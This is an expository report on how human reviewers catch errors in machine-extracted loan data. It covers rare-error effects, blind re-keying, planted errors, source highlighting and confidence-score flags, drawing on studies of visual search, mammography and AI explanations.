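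The effect of the criterion depends on how clear the error is. If the reviewer compares a misread digit with the page, d′ might be 6, and the formula gives a detection rate of 99% when 1% of values are wrong and 97% when 0.1% are. For a doubtful case, such as a bonus included in monthly income, d′ might be 2. The reviewer would then catch 84% of the errors if half the values were wrong, but only 10% at the bank's 1%. If reviewers behave this way, rarity lowers the detection of definition errors much more than that of misread digits. A lender can partly offset this by telling reviewers that a miss is worse than a false correction, which lowers the best threshold.

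### Slips of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that many people saw the rare target but had already pressed the "absent" key, because they had pressed it so many times in a row.

In one experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their answer to the previous picture. Nobody was told whether their answers were right.

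| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction key | Missed, correction key, before corrections | Missed, correction key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People with the key undid most of their misses on the rarest targets, and 94% of all corrections were of misses. Participants without the key also slowed down after missing a rare target, even though they got no feedback, so some must have noticed the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. That is too strong a conclusion from ten people per group, since the miss rate with the key still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer.

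Later studies limited the claim to easy searches. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that in difficult searches neither a correction key nor a request to confirm each answer removed the effect. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips of the hand explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, while the students averaged under three seconds on a picture.

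A reviewer who presses Enter fifty times to accept fifty fields works more like the students. Some of her misses will be slips, which she could fix with almost no effort if a key took her back to the previous field. The key wouldn't help with errors she never noticed.

### When the task is to compare two things

A reviewer compares the pre-filled value with the document and decides whether they agree, which is a different task from searching a bag for a weapon. Officials who check faces against identity cards make the same kind of comparison, and genuine cards vastly outnumber fake ones.

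In 2014, Papesh and Goldinger showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when one pair in ten was a mismatch than when half were, even when they could correct their answers. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity cards, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. Experience does not seem to prevent these errors, since security professionals also missed rare fake cards in *When experience does not promote expertise*.

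Fingerprint comparison shows the same pattern. According to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Growns and Kukucka found in 2021 that people missed more matches when few pairs of prints came from the same source, and wrongly declared more matches when most pairs did. The bank's reviewers are in the second situation, because nearly every value they see matches the document.

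Feedback strengthens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments that told people after each picture whether they were right, presumably because every "correct, no target" reminded them how rare targets were. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with feedback, and one group found the same for faces. Bank reviewers rarely learn straight away that they have accepted a wrong value, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. However, Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of the rarest targets without any feedback, so removing feedback doesn't guarantee accurate checking.

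Without feedback, people may even broaden what they count as an error. When researchers made blue dots rarer in a series of blue and purple ones, people began to call purple dots blue. A reviewer who seldom finds a real error might start to "correct" harmless differences, such as a missing full stop in an employer's name.

### How much of a better machine's gain survives

Suppose the invented bank buys better software, and wrong values fall from 500 a day to 50. Reviewers used to catch 80% of them and miss 100 a day. If they still caught 80%, they would miss ten a day, but at the 61% catch rate in the table above, they would miss about 20. The 2005 experiment suggests a similar figure. The miss rate there rose from 16% to 30% when targets went from one picture in ten to one in 100. If the reviewers' miss rate rose in the same proportion, from 20% to 37.5%, they would miss about 19.

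So the bank keeps most of the gain. Even if reviewers stopped looking altogether, only 50 errors would get through, half as many as before. New software is certain to reduce the remaining errors if its own error rate is below the rate left after review with the current software, here 0.2% of fields.

The gain from a modest improvement in extraction disappears if the reviewers' miss rate rises by the same factor as the errors fall. If the number of wrong values falls from 500 to 250 and the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, reviewers still miss 100 errors.

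Something similar happened in Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In 10,000 bags, players would miss eight of the 100 appearances of an item that is in 1% of bags, and seven of the ten appearances of an item that is in 0.1%. At those miss rates, the bank's tenfold improvement would reduce missed errors only from 40 a day to about 37.

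The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of frequency, because it is between different items and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. But Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks players adjusted to how often each item appeared. Reviewers may do the same with kinds of error. They could stay alert to misread digits, which they see every day, and stop looking for missing parentheses that make a loss look like a profit.

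Reviewers can also choose to check less when errors are rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows how often an AI's drafts are wrong and chooses how long to check each one. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, c the minutes lost if an error gets through, and R the minutes needed to repair one. If p is the chance that an undetected error remains, another minute of checking saves p(c − R)/κ minutes on average. The worker stops when that saving falls to one minute, which happens at p = κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, p is then about 0.85%, whether 30% or 2% of the drafts were wrong to begin with. A better machine therefore saves the worker time but leaves just as many errors, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

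People seldom know the true error rate, and a reviewer who overestimates the machine's accuracy will stop checking too soon. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it knew the true rate. The test used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. There seems to be no published experiment that varies the error rate of AI output and counts the errors human reviewers catch at each rate.

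### Why blind re-keying should hold up better

In blind re-keying, a second keyer types an entry for every field without seeing the machine's value, so she can't get used to the machine being right. Software then compares the two values, using the same threshold whether there are five errors a day or 500.

Two search experiments that Becker and colleagues describe support this reasoning. In one, researchers asked people which object looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. In the other, people first picked the most similar object and then said whether it was a target, and the effect returned in the yes-or-no answers. Typing a value resembles picking an object, and accepting a pre-filled value resembles giving the yes-or-no answer.

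The double-entry studies give some indirect evidence. Double entry removed about 88% of the errors both at the Japanese kidney registry and in the Danish check-box fields, although errors were one-ninth as common in the Danish fields. The Danish figure is based on only eight errors, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

Rarity can still affect re-keying when a field is usually empty, such as "other income" for applicants who mostly have none. The keyer has to search the documents for something that probably isn't there, which is an ordinary low-prevalence search. If she gives up early and the machine has also missed the value, the two blanks match and the comparison doesn't catch the error.

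Adjudication may also get worse when machine errors are rare. With 500 machine errors and 150 keyer slips a day, the machine is wrong in about three-quarters of the mismatches. If its errors fall to 50, it is right in three-quarters of them, and an adjudicator may get into the habit of siding with it. Hiding which entry came from the machine should help. Nobody appears to have directly compared blind re-keying with confirm-or-correct review at several error rates, which would show how much protection re-keying gives.

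### What keeps people alert

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task in 2007 to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people's answers and having two people search together, and only one change helped. Other researchers have since shown people which parts of a picture they had not looked at, or filmed them as they worked, without reducing the effect. Results for two searchers are mixed. Chen and Howe say that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, which is discouraging for a bank that has two people confirm the same pre-filled value.

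Adding bursts of frequent targets was the change that worked. Participants searched x-rays of 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. Ten times during the search, the researchers inserted 40 bags, half of them with weapons, and told participants after each of these whether they were right. Participants then missed no more of the rare weapons than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one. Two later studies, with cervical cancer screeners and airport staff, found better recognition as well. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures, so a bank would have to repeat the bursts throughout the day.

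Planted errors can be spread through the work instead. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 pictures. In one condition they scattered 50 extra pictures through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In another they put 50 extra pictures, half with a T, in a single block. Both conditions raised detection in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

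The benefit was mostly confined to the kind of target they planted. When students looked for both T and O, detection of each letter improved more the more often that letter appeared in the planted pictures. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students' eyes went more readily to shapes like the planted ones, not because they inspected more objects. Wolfe's group had similarly found that a water bottle appearing in 44% of bags did not improve detection of a rare gun. A bank that plants only swapped digits should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at spotting swapped digits, but perhaps no better at spotting a bonus in the income field. The planted errors need to reproduce the full variety of the machine's real mistakes.

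Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the practice of Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements. In their laboratory test of planted targets, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. When the targets were letters, people found more of them but probably also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with shapes like tumours gave similar results, and Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. The method also took more time than the number of images suggests, because people in the letter experiment took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

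False alarms matter less to a bank than to a cancer clinic, because a second look at the payslip can undo a wrong correction. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10%, the invented bank would have to plant 5,000 wrong values a day, which is 10% more work. If reviewers behaved as the formula predicts for d′ = 4, they would miss about 37 of the machine's 500 errors instead of about 99, but they would make about 270 false corrections a day instead of 40. The bank would check about 80 extra fields for each extra error caught, which is less work than re-keying everything. This calculation assumes that planted and real errors look alike.

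Another possibility is to tell reviewers they have missed errors when they haven't. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that this works, as does making people care more about the task itself. But an employer would have to deceive its staff for as long as it used the method, which would probably stop working once they found out. Planted errors don't require deception. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets in advance, because no clinic could hide them from its radiologists. Truthful feedback on ordinary work isn't available, because a bank that already knew which values were wrong wouldn't need a reviewer.

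Many countries already require airports to plant targets during normal work, using Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the x-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports the picture, she immediately learns that it was planted. Authorities use the results to train and assess screeners, and those whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues think the planted images may also directly improve the detection of real weapons, but their own evidence comes from students looking for letters.

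Unlike a fake gun, which disappears from the screen once the screener has responded, a planted income figure stays in the database. In the bank's example, reviewers would accept about 370 of the 5,000 planted errors each day. The software would have to restore the original value in every one of them before anyone made a lending decision, and a fault in that step could put more wrong values into the files than the reviewers had been missing.

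## Does showing the source passage beside each field help reviewers find errors?

Source highlighting is meant to make checking easier by marking the place in the document that each value came from. When a reviewer clicks on "net pay", for example, the payslip opens at the right page with a coloured box around 3,412.50. She doesn't have to search for the figure, which could take most of her time in a long document such as 81 pages of company accounts.

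A reviewer may compare the machine's value with the same figure the machine extracted it from. If the machine used the wrong figure, the two still match.

### How software links a value to the page

For each word on the payslip, OCR software stores the text and the corners of a rectangle around it, which the review screen uses to draw a box. Identifying which word to box is harder, because a language model writes its answer as new text instead of picking words from the OCR list.

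Some systems have the model quote the source. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, describe two such systems that the drug companies Bayer and Roche built to recover details from old animal studies. With each value, the model returns the words it relied on, the page number and the section name. Software can then search the OCR text for those words and highlight them. Other systems have the model give a location, either as the coordinates of a box or as the position of the words in the OCR list.

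Software that searches for the value alone can find the wrong place when a number appears more than once. On a January payslip, gross pay for the month and for the year to date can be the same figure, and net pay appears again on the bank statement. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how often such a search finds the right place. Language models wrote summaries of basketball games from tables averaging 644 entries per game. In one version, the model wrote a reference to a table entry wherever a number belonged, and software filled in the number. In the other, software searched the summary for each value in the table and linked any matches. In 20 games, more than 99% of the model's references pointed to the right entry, while the search was right only 35% or 46% of the time, depending on the model.

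Recording the source when the model produces the value is therefore better than looking for it afterwards. However, the basketball tables were clean data, and a model has more chances to point to the wrong place in a scanned payslip.

Merged cells are one reason. In a set of accounts, the heading "2025" may span two columns, one for the group and one for the parent company. OCR software reads the heading once, and the system has to work out which columns it covers. If it gets this wrong, it can draw the box around the right number but record that number under the wrong year.

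A computed value does not appear in the source document. If the lender's field is annual income and the machine multiplied the monthly figure by twelve, the screen can show only the monthly figure as the source. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues let the model write a formula that refers to each of its inputs, so that a reader can check the calculation as well as the source. In one of their examples, a reader could see from the formula that the model had added one to its inputs for no reason.

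The model can also return a quotation that isn't in the document. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract passages from ten documents, three of the passages came from a different document. An exact search for such a quotation finds nothing, so the screen can warn the reviewer. But many real quotations also fail an exact search, because the OCR software misread a letter or the model wrote 3412.5 for 3,412.50. A system that accepts near matches to avoid false warnings might link 3,412.50 to 3,472.50. Allowing small differences in the words but none in the digits would be safer.

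Links can also break later. Jap, Saldanha and colleagues (2018), in *Response to ‘Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction’*, point out that two PDF versions of the same report may have the same table on different pages. They recommend keeping the source file with the link. A lender would have to rebuild the links if an applicant sent a clearer scan of her payslip.

### Why cheaper checking should mean more checking

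The case for highlighting the source passage rests on a theory about why people accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If checking takes less effort, more people will do it.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

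The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits on the largest mazes (50 by 50). Other participants got the path in words ("left, up, right"), which was hard to follow, and they accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

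People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The bonus in the emissions experiment was much smaller and had no meaningful effect.

If reviewers behave like this, highlighting should help most with values that are hard to find, such as net profit in a long set of accounts. It should help less with net pay on a one-page payslip, which reviewers can find in seconds anyway.

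Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw on other people's experiments to argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. They list 29 comparisons. Explanations clearly helped a person and an AI do better together than either did alone in only five of them, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. Most of the other explanations showed what had influenced the AI, such as the words that led it to call a film review positive, but those words don't prove that the review is positive. For a simple factual question, such as where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer.

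Fok and Weld also describe a maze in which highlighting would probably fail. The maze has three exits, and the person has to find the nearest one. The AI highlights a path to one exit, which proves that this exit can be reached, but another might be closer, so the person still has to solve the rest of the maze. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the shortest path to each exit would help, but they didn't test this. Many fields in a loan file pose the same problem as the maze, because a payslip contains several amounts and only one is correct.

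### A gross figure in the net pay field

Suppose again that the machine has put the applicant's gross pay of 4,150.00 in the net pay field, where 3,412.50 belongs. The reviewer clicks on the field, and the screen zooms in on a yellow box around 4,150.00. The number in the box matches the number in the field, so she accepts it.

The highlight shows the reviewer that 4,150.00 appears on the payslip, but not that it is the applicant's net pay. Without the highlight, she might have looked for the words "net pay" and found 3,412.50 beside them. The highlight saves her time because she doesn't have to search the payslip, but she could have noticed the error while searching.

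Entering gross pay in the net pay field can change the lending decision. If the applicant's debts cost her 1,400 a month and the lender's limit is 40% of net pay, her true figure of 41.0% is over the limit. With the mistake, the figure is 33.7% and she passes.

Highlighting the source passage could even stop blind re-keying from catching errors. If the machine wrongly extracted the gross figure from a payslip and that figure is highlighted, the second keyer may also type 4,150.00, and the two entries will match. A bank that wants to save its keyers time could open the document at the right page without marking a value on it.

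### What happened when people checked with links

Most experiments have found that links to the source save time, but they disagree about whether people catch more errors.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check four basketball summaries each against the tables. Two of the four had links that showed the source of a number when the cursor was over it. People found errors no more often with the links than without, but they took 20% less time and were slightly more confident in their answers. On average, half of the summaries contained a wrong number, which the researchers created by replacing a reference to one table entry with a reference to another of similar value. The links should have exposed these errors. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37, and the link showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

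In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. One group saw coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, and took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that gives people interactive evidence for the answers of web agents, AI programs that look things up online. The two studies found opposite effects on how people judged wrong answers.

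| | Correct when the AI was right, without and with highlights or evidence | Correct when the AI was wrong, without and with highlights or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 78.8%, 84.5% | 72.2%, 54.8% |
| *HANSEL* | 89.3%, 96.4% | 60.7%, 67.9% |

The *HANSEL* gains are small. The percentages fit 28 trials in each condition, which would mean the tool added only two correct responses when the agent was wrong. The drop among Nguyen's students is larger, although individual scores varied a lot. This may be because a highlight can show that the model used a fact from the question but not that it used the fact correctly. The students also had only two minutes per question, so some may have relied on the highlights instead of working through the answer.

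Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often than wrong, so highlights should still improve accuracy over a whole set of answers. At the rates in their study, that holds when fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. But a bank needs to count misses separately. If the same rates applied to the invented bank, highlighting would raise the share of values that reviewers judged correctly from 78.8% to 84.2%, but it would also raise the number of wrong values they missed each day from 139 to 226.

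A trial with medical researchers is closer to a bank's work because they were extracting data, not judging an AI's answers. *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Tianjing Li, 2025) describes how 26 pairs each extracted data from six journal articles, using each of three methods on two articles. In the first method, the less experienced person extracted the data and the more experienced one checked it. The second was the same, except that the extractor also used software to flag the source of each value in the article, so that the checker could go straight to it. In the third, the two people extracted the data independently and then compared their answers.

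After checking, errors remained in 17% of items with the flags, 16% without them and 15% with independent extraction, so the flags didn't help checkers find more errors. Flagged checking took about 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary checking, but 46 minutes less than independent extraction. An earlier analysis by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time*, found that ordinary and flagged checking both took around 90 minutes.

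Software that places highlights automatically would avoid placing flags by hand, so the extra 20 minutes may not apply to a bank. The error rates are harder to dismiss, because the checkers were experienced and had flags for the values they were checking. They may have done no better partly because the trial counted missing items as errors, and an extractor who overlooked an item had nothing to flag.

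### EndoExtract

The group that compared language models with a research assistant on ultrasound reports also designed a review screen for the same work. In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) first watched two research assistants at work. The assistants kept the report and a spreadsheet side by side, and they highlighted the same few diagnostic passages in every report before typing anything. They trusted measurements but doubted anything that needed interpretation, such as whether a report ruled out a particular type of lesion.

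As its language model extracts values from a report, EndoExtract stores the sentences that support them, and one click opens the report with those sentences marked. The system marks them in the original PDF instead of copying them into the review table, so that reviewers see them in context. Reviewers must check five interpretive fields and can open more than 150 others. The system leaves out confidence scores, which can affect how reviewers divide their attention.

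A sonographer, an epidemiologist, a health technology analyst and a research coordinator tried EndoExtract in a workshop. The researchers report that the work felt like checking and correcting instead of entering data from scratch. Highlights made text fields easier to judge, but numbers still took effort to check because reviewers had to work out what each one referred to in the report. The reviewers said they could skim parts of a report if the evidence was highlighted. They worried that a reassuring screen could encourage people to skim too much and miss errors, and EndoExtract has no safeguard against this.

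The workshop didn't count errors, so it can't show whether the screen helps people catch them. The choice of which fields to make optional is also questionable. *EndoExtract* describes the optional fields as quantitative, but only six of the 185 fields in Li and colleagues' accuracy study, which used the same kind of report, were numbers. Another 157 were choices from a fixed list, and EndoExtract's model got 77.3% of those right. If the two lists are similar, most of the optional fields are of the type on which the model is least accurate, with about 36 wrong per report. The highlights for those fields help only if someone opens them.

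### How much of the page to show

A review screen can mark the exact value, mark a larger region such as the whole line or table, or show the page with no marks. Software finds the right region more easily than the right value. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (2021) tested ExaCT, a tool that proposes up to five sentences for each item and highlights the relevant words. For 81% of the items, at least one of the five sentences was relevant more than 80% of the time. Fully correct answers were uncommon for most items, so reviewers often had to change the sentence or the highlighted words. Because the proposed answer is often wrong, showing the surrounding sentences as well gives reviewers a good chance of finding the right one.

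The source passage shown beside a field has to be large enough for the reviewer to decide whether the value is correct. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims against either a fixed selection of source sentences or a list ordered by usefulness, which they could keep reading. They reached a correct verdict 74% of the time with the fixed selection and 94% with the ranked list. Wrong verdicts were rare with both (3% and 1%), so the fixed selection mostly failed by leaving people unable to decide. With the ranked list they read 2.48 sentences on average, only slightly more than the 1.88 they needed.

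Showing only part of an explanation may also make people think more. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people got a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. A box around the payslip's whole table of earnings and deductions works in a similar way, because the reviewer has to find the net pay line herself.

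The table shows what a reviewer could see with each display. Its entries are inferred from how the displays work, because none of these experiments compared all three on the same documents.

| Error | Only the value marked | Whole line or table marked, with its headings | Whole page, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | Easy to see | Easy to see | Visible once she finds the figure |
| Gross pay in the net pay field | Hidden | The label "gross pay" is visible | Visible if she looks for "net pay" |
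| Figure from last year's column | Hidden | Visible if the region includes the year | Visible if she checks the heading |
| One-off bonus counted as regular income | Hidden | Visible if the bonus has its own line and she knows the rule | Visible if she knows the rule |
| Invented value | Nothing to mark, which is a warning | Nothing to mark, which is a warning | She finds out only by searching |
| Omission | Nothing to mark | Nothing to mark | She finds out only by searching |

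Highlighting only the value works best for misread digits. People in the emissions experiment already caught 82% of such errors without highlights, compared with 31% of the figures that broke a rule. A bank that highlights only the value may therefore speed up the checking its reviewers already do well without helping them catch more of the harder errors.

A bank can easily widen the highlight to include the label and column heading, which would expose the error in the worked example. It could also mark the other candidate amounts. *eTracer* (2026), a tool for checking AI answers, uses green for passages that support a sentence and red for passages that contradict it. On the payslip, the software could mark 4,150.00 as the source and use a second colour for every other amount whose label contains "pay". The reviewer would then see 3,412.50 next to "net pay", much as Fok and Weld's maze solver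 would see the paths to all three exits.

A quotation doesn't define the field either, even when the surrounding text is shown. At Bayer, the model quoted its source text for every value. For the method of anaesthesia, which many reports don't mention, only 32.5% of the values it returned were right. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues used the quotations to separate two causes of error. Sometimes the model had looked in the wrong section, which a reviewer can see from the page. At other times it had found the right section but misinterpreted it. To catch that error, a reviewer has to read the passage and know what the field means.

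### When there is nothing to highlight

Highlighting helps least with omissions, because the software can't mark a passage it never used. Suppose an applicant's bank statement shows repayments on three loans and the software finds two. The screen lists two debts, each with a correct highlight, so the reviewer confirms both and moves on. Checking each highlight carefully may even make her more confident that the list is complete.

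Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude look for relevant passages in documents from which a person had extracted 206. Claude returned 26 relevant passages with one set of instructions and 47 with another. In both cases, more than half of what it returned was irrelevant or belonged under a different field. A reviewer who followed every link could have removed those passages and still ended up with most of the data missing. These were open-ended questions about planning policy, and a model would do much better on a payslip, but long lists in financial documents cause the same problem.

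A bank could instead highlight the amounts the machine didn't use, which the software can identify once the machine has linked its values to the page. On the bank statement, the third loan repayment would then stand out as an outgoing payment that no field accounts for. Groceries and rent would be highlighted in the same colour, so the software would need to limit the marks, for instance to payments that recur each month. Without such a limit, this wouldn't work on 81 pages of accounts, because far too many numbers would be highlighted.

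The experts in the EndoExtract workshop preferred a blank to a value the report didn't support, and they wanted the system to mark every empty field so that they didn't have to look for the gaps. For a field such as passport number, which every applicant should have, a marked blank is enough to send the reviewer back to the document. Marking blanks doesn't help with the missing third loan, because a list of two debts has no empty field for it.

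## Do confidence scores draw attention away from unflagged fields?

Source highlighting treats every field alike, but confidence scores steer the reviewer towards some fields and away from others. If the screen shows 0.62 beside the passport number and 0.99 beside net pay, she will probably look harder at the passport number. A simpler screen hides the numbers and flags every field that scores below a threshold. The reviewer may then assume that the unflagged fields are right and stop checking them, although some are wrong.

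### Where the scores come from

OCR software gives each character a recognition score for how closely the shape on the page fits the character it output. A smudged 7 that could be a 1 scores low, but a sharply printed 4,150.00 scores high even if it is the gross figure and the field is for net pay.

A language model writes a value in short pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score, for example by multiplying them. If the model writes 3,412.50 in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99, the score is 0.88. Long values tend to score lower than short ones because there are more probabilities to multiply, so a designer may prefer to use the average or the lowest probability.

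A bank can also ask the model to score its own confidence. In Jin and colleagues' tests at OCBC, a model gave a score of 94% to a print time it had extracted for the date-of-issue field.

The last common method is to run the model several times and count how often it returns the same value, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a variant in *QE4PE*, a study of professional translators. They ran a translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and highlighted words whose probabilities varied a lot between runs.

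All four methods are better suited to values that are hard to read than to fields that are hard to define. A model that wrongly includes a one-off bonus in monthly income may do so on every run and assign that answer a high probability each time.

### What calibration means

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of values that are right. For example, 60% of the values that score 0.60 should be right. The table shows what calibrated scores might look like at the invented bank, where 500 of the day's 50,000 values are wrong.

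| Score | Fields | Average score | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 45,920 | 0.998 | 92 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 3,400 | 0.96 | 136 |
| Below 0.90 | 680 | 0.60 | 272 |

To be useful, scores have to separate right values from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. A machine that gave every field 0.99 would be perfectly calibrated at this bank, because 99% of its values are right, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the other 1%. The scores in the table separate right and wrong values well, since the 680 lowest-scoring fields are 1.4% of the total and contain 54% of the errors. Flagging only these fields, though, would leave 228 wrong values unflagged. Flagging everything below 0.99 would catch 408 errors (82%), but nine in ten flags would be on correct values.

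Confidence scores can separate right values from wrong ones well, as they did in Kumar's invoice system. There, 99.1% of the highest-rated values were right and 26% of all values were wrong, so at most about 3% of the wrong values can have had the highest rating. But at least a quarter of all values must have had a lower rating, so a bank that flagged all of those would give its reviewers a lot to check.

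### When flags help and when they do harm

The hypothesis is that flags raise the detection rate in flagged fields and lower it in the rest, compared with what the same reviewers would achieve on the same documents without scores. Whether the bank gains overall depends on how many of the errors have flags. If s is the share of errors in flagged fields, the overall detection rate with flags is

s × d(flagged) + (1 − s) × d(unflagged),

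and flags help only if this is higher than d(no scores), the detection rate without them.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without scores. With flags, they catch 90% of the errors in flagged fields and 20% of the others. If flags cover 60% of the errors, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the bank catches 310 of its 500 errors instead of 300. If flags cover only half, the rate is 0.55 and the bank catches 275, which is 25 fewer than without scores, even though reviewers do better on the flagged fields.

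The break-even value of s is

(d(no scores) − d(unflagged)) / (d(flagged) − d(unflagged)).

It depends heavily on how much checking survives in the unflagged fields. The table keeps the other two rates at 60% and 90%.

| Detection rate in unflagged fields | Share of errors that flags must cover to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 0% | 67% |

With a threshold of 0.90, flags cover 54% of the invented bank's errors, just below break-even if reviewers catch 20% of the unflagged errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the number of errors caught to about 386, but only if reviewers still catch 90% of flagged errors when most flags are false alarms. If they dismiss more flags and that rate drops to 70%, they catch about 304 errors, almost the same as without scores.

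### The case for showing scores

Seeing scores could never hurt a reviewer who made the best use of them, because she could always ignore them. The signal detection formula used earlier for rare errors shows how much she could gain. With a d′ of 4 and no scores, she catches 80% of the bank's errors. Now suppose the bank flags the 680 fields that score below 0.90. Two in five of those values are wrong, so it makes sense for her to correct them on weaker evidence, and she catches 97% of the errors there. Only 0.46% of the other values are wrong, so she needs stronger evidence to change one, and she catches only 74% of the errors there. Overall she misses about 66 errors a day instead of 99, and makes about 28 false corrections instead of 40.

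A sensible reviewer would therefore check unflagged fields somewhat less. This becomes harmful only when she cuts back further than the scores justify.

Most evidence from real reviewers comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read breast x-rays (mammograms) from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that doctors found after screening had passed the x-ray as clear. The software marked only 16 of these 31 cancers, but the radiologists still identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with its help, compared with 32.2% without it.

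With the marks, radiologists also recalled more healthy women for tests, 23.9% against 16.9% without them. The d′ was about 0.5 in both cases, which suggests that the marks made radiologists more willing to recall a patient but no better at recognising cancer. A bank might still welcome this change, since false corrections cost it less than misses.

Professionals also don't simply follow the software's suggestions. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks and still found 19.5% more cancers with it. The radiologists alone found 41 of 49 lesions and the software found 40. Each found some that the other missed, which is when flags help most. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, readers of chest x-rays missed 117 lesions on their own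 and accepted 78 of them once the software had marked them.

The chest x-ray software detected 42 of 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of 20 obscure ones. If extraction scores have the same weakness, flags will cover most misread digits but far fewer definition errors, which reviewers are already worst at catching.

### Cancers without a mark

The strongest evidence that marks can do harm also comes from mammography. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 film readers judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, while seeing the output of detection software. The researchers chose the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. A second group of 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software and, on average, detected significantly more of the cancers. The gap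 was widest for the cancers the software had failed to mark.

The break-even condition predicts this result for a low s. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately included far more software failures than would occur in a clinic, so the study doesn't show that the software did harm in ordinary screening. The two groups also contained different people, who may have differed in skill.

Laboratory experiments with students found the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarises earlier work by Kunar's group, in which people found more cancers when the software marked the right place than when it showed no marks. They missed far more when the software left a cancer unmarked or marked the wrong spot. In experiments by Drew and others, people searched for a letter T among Ls using software marks, and wrong marks harmed performance more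 when the targets were rare.

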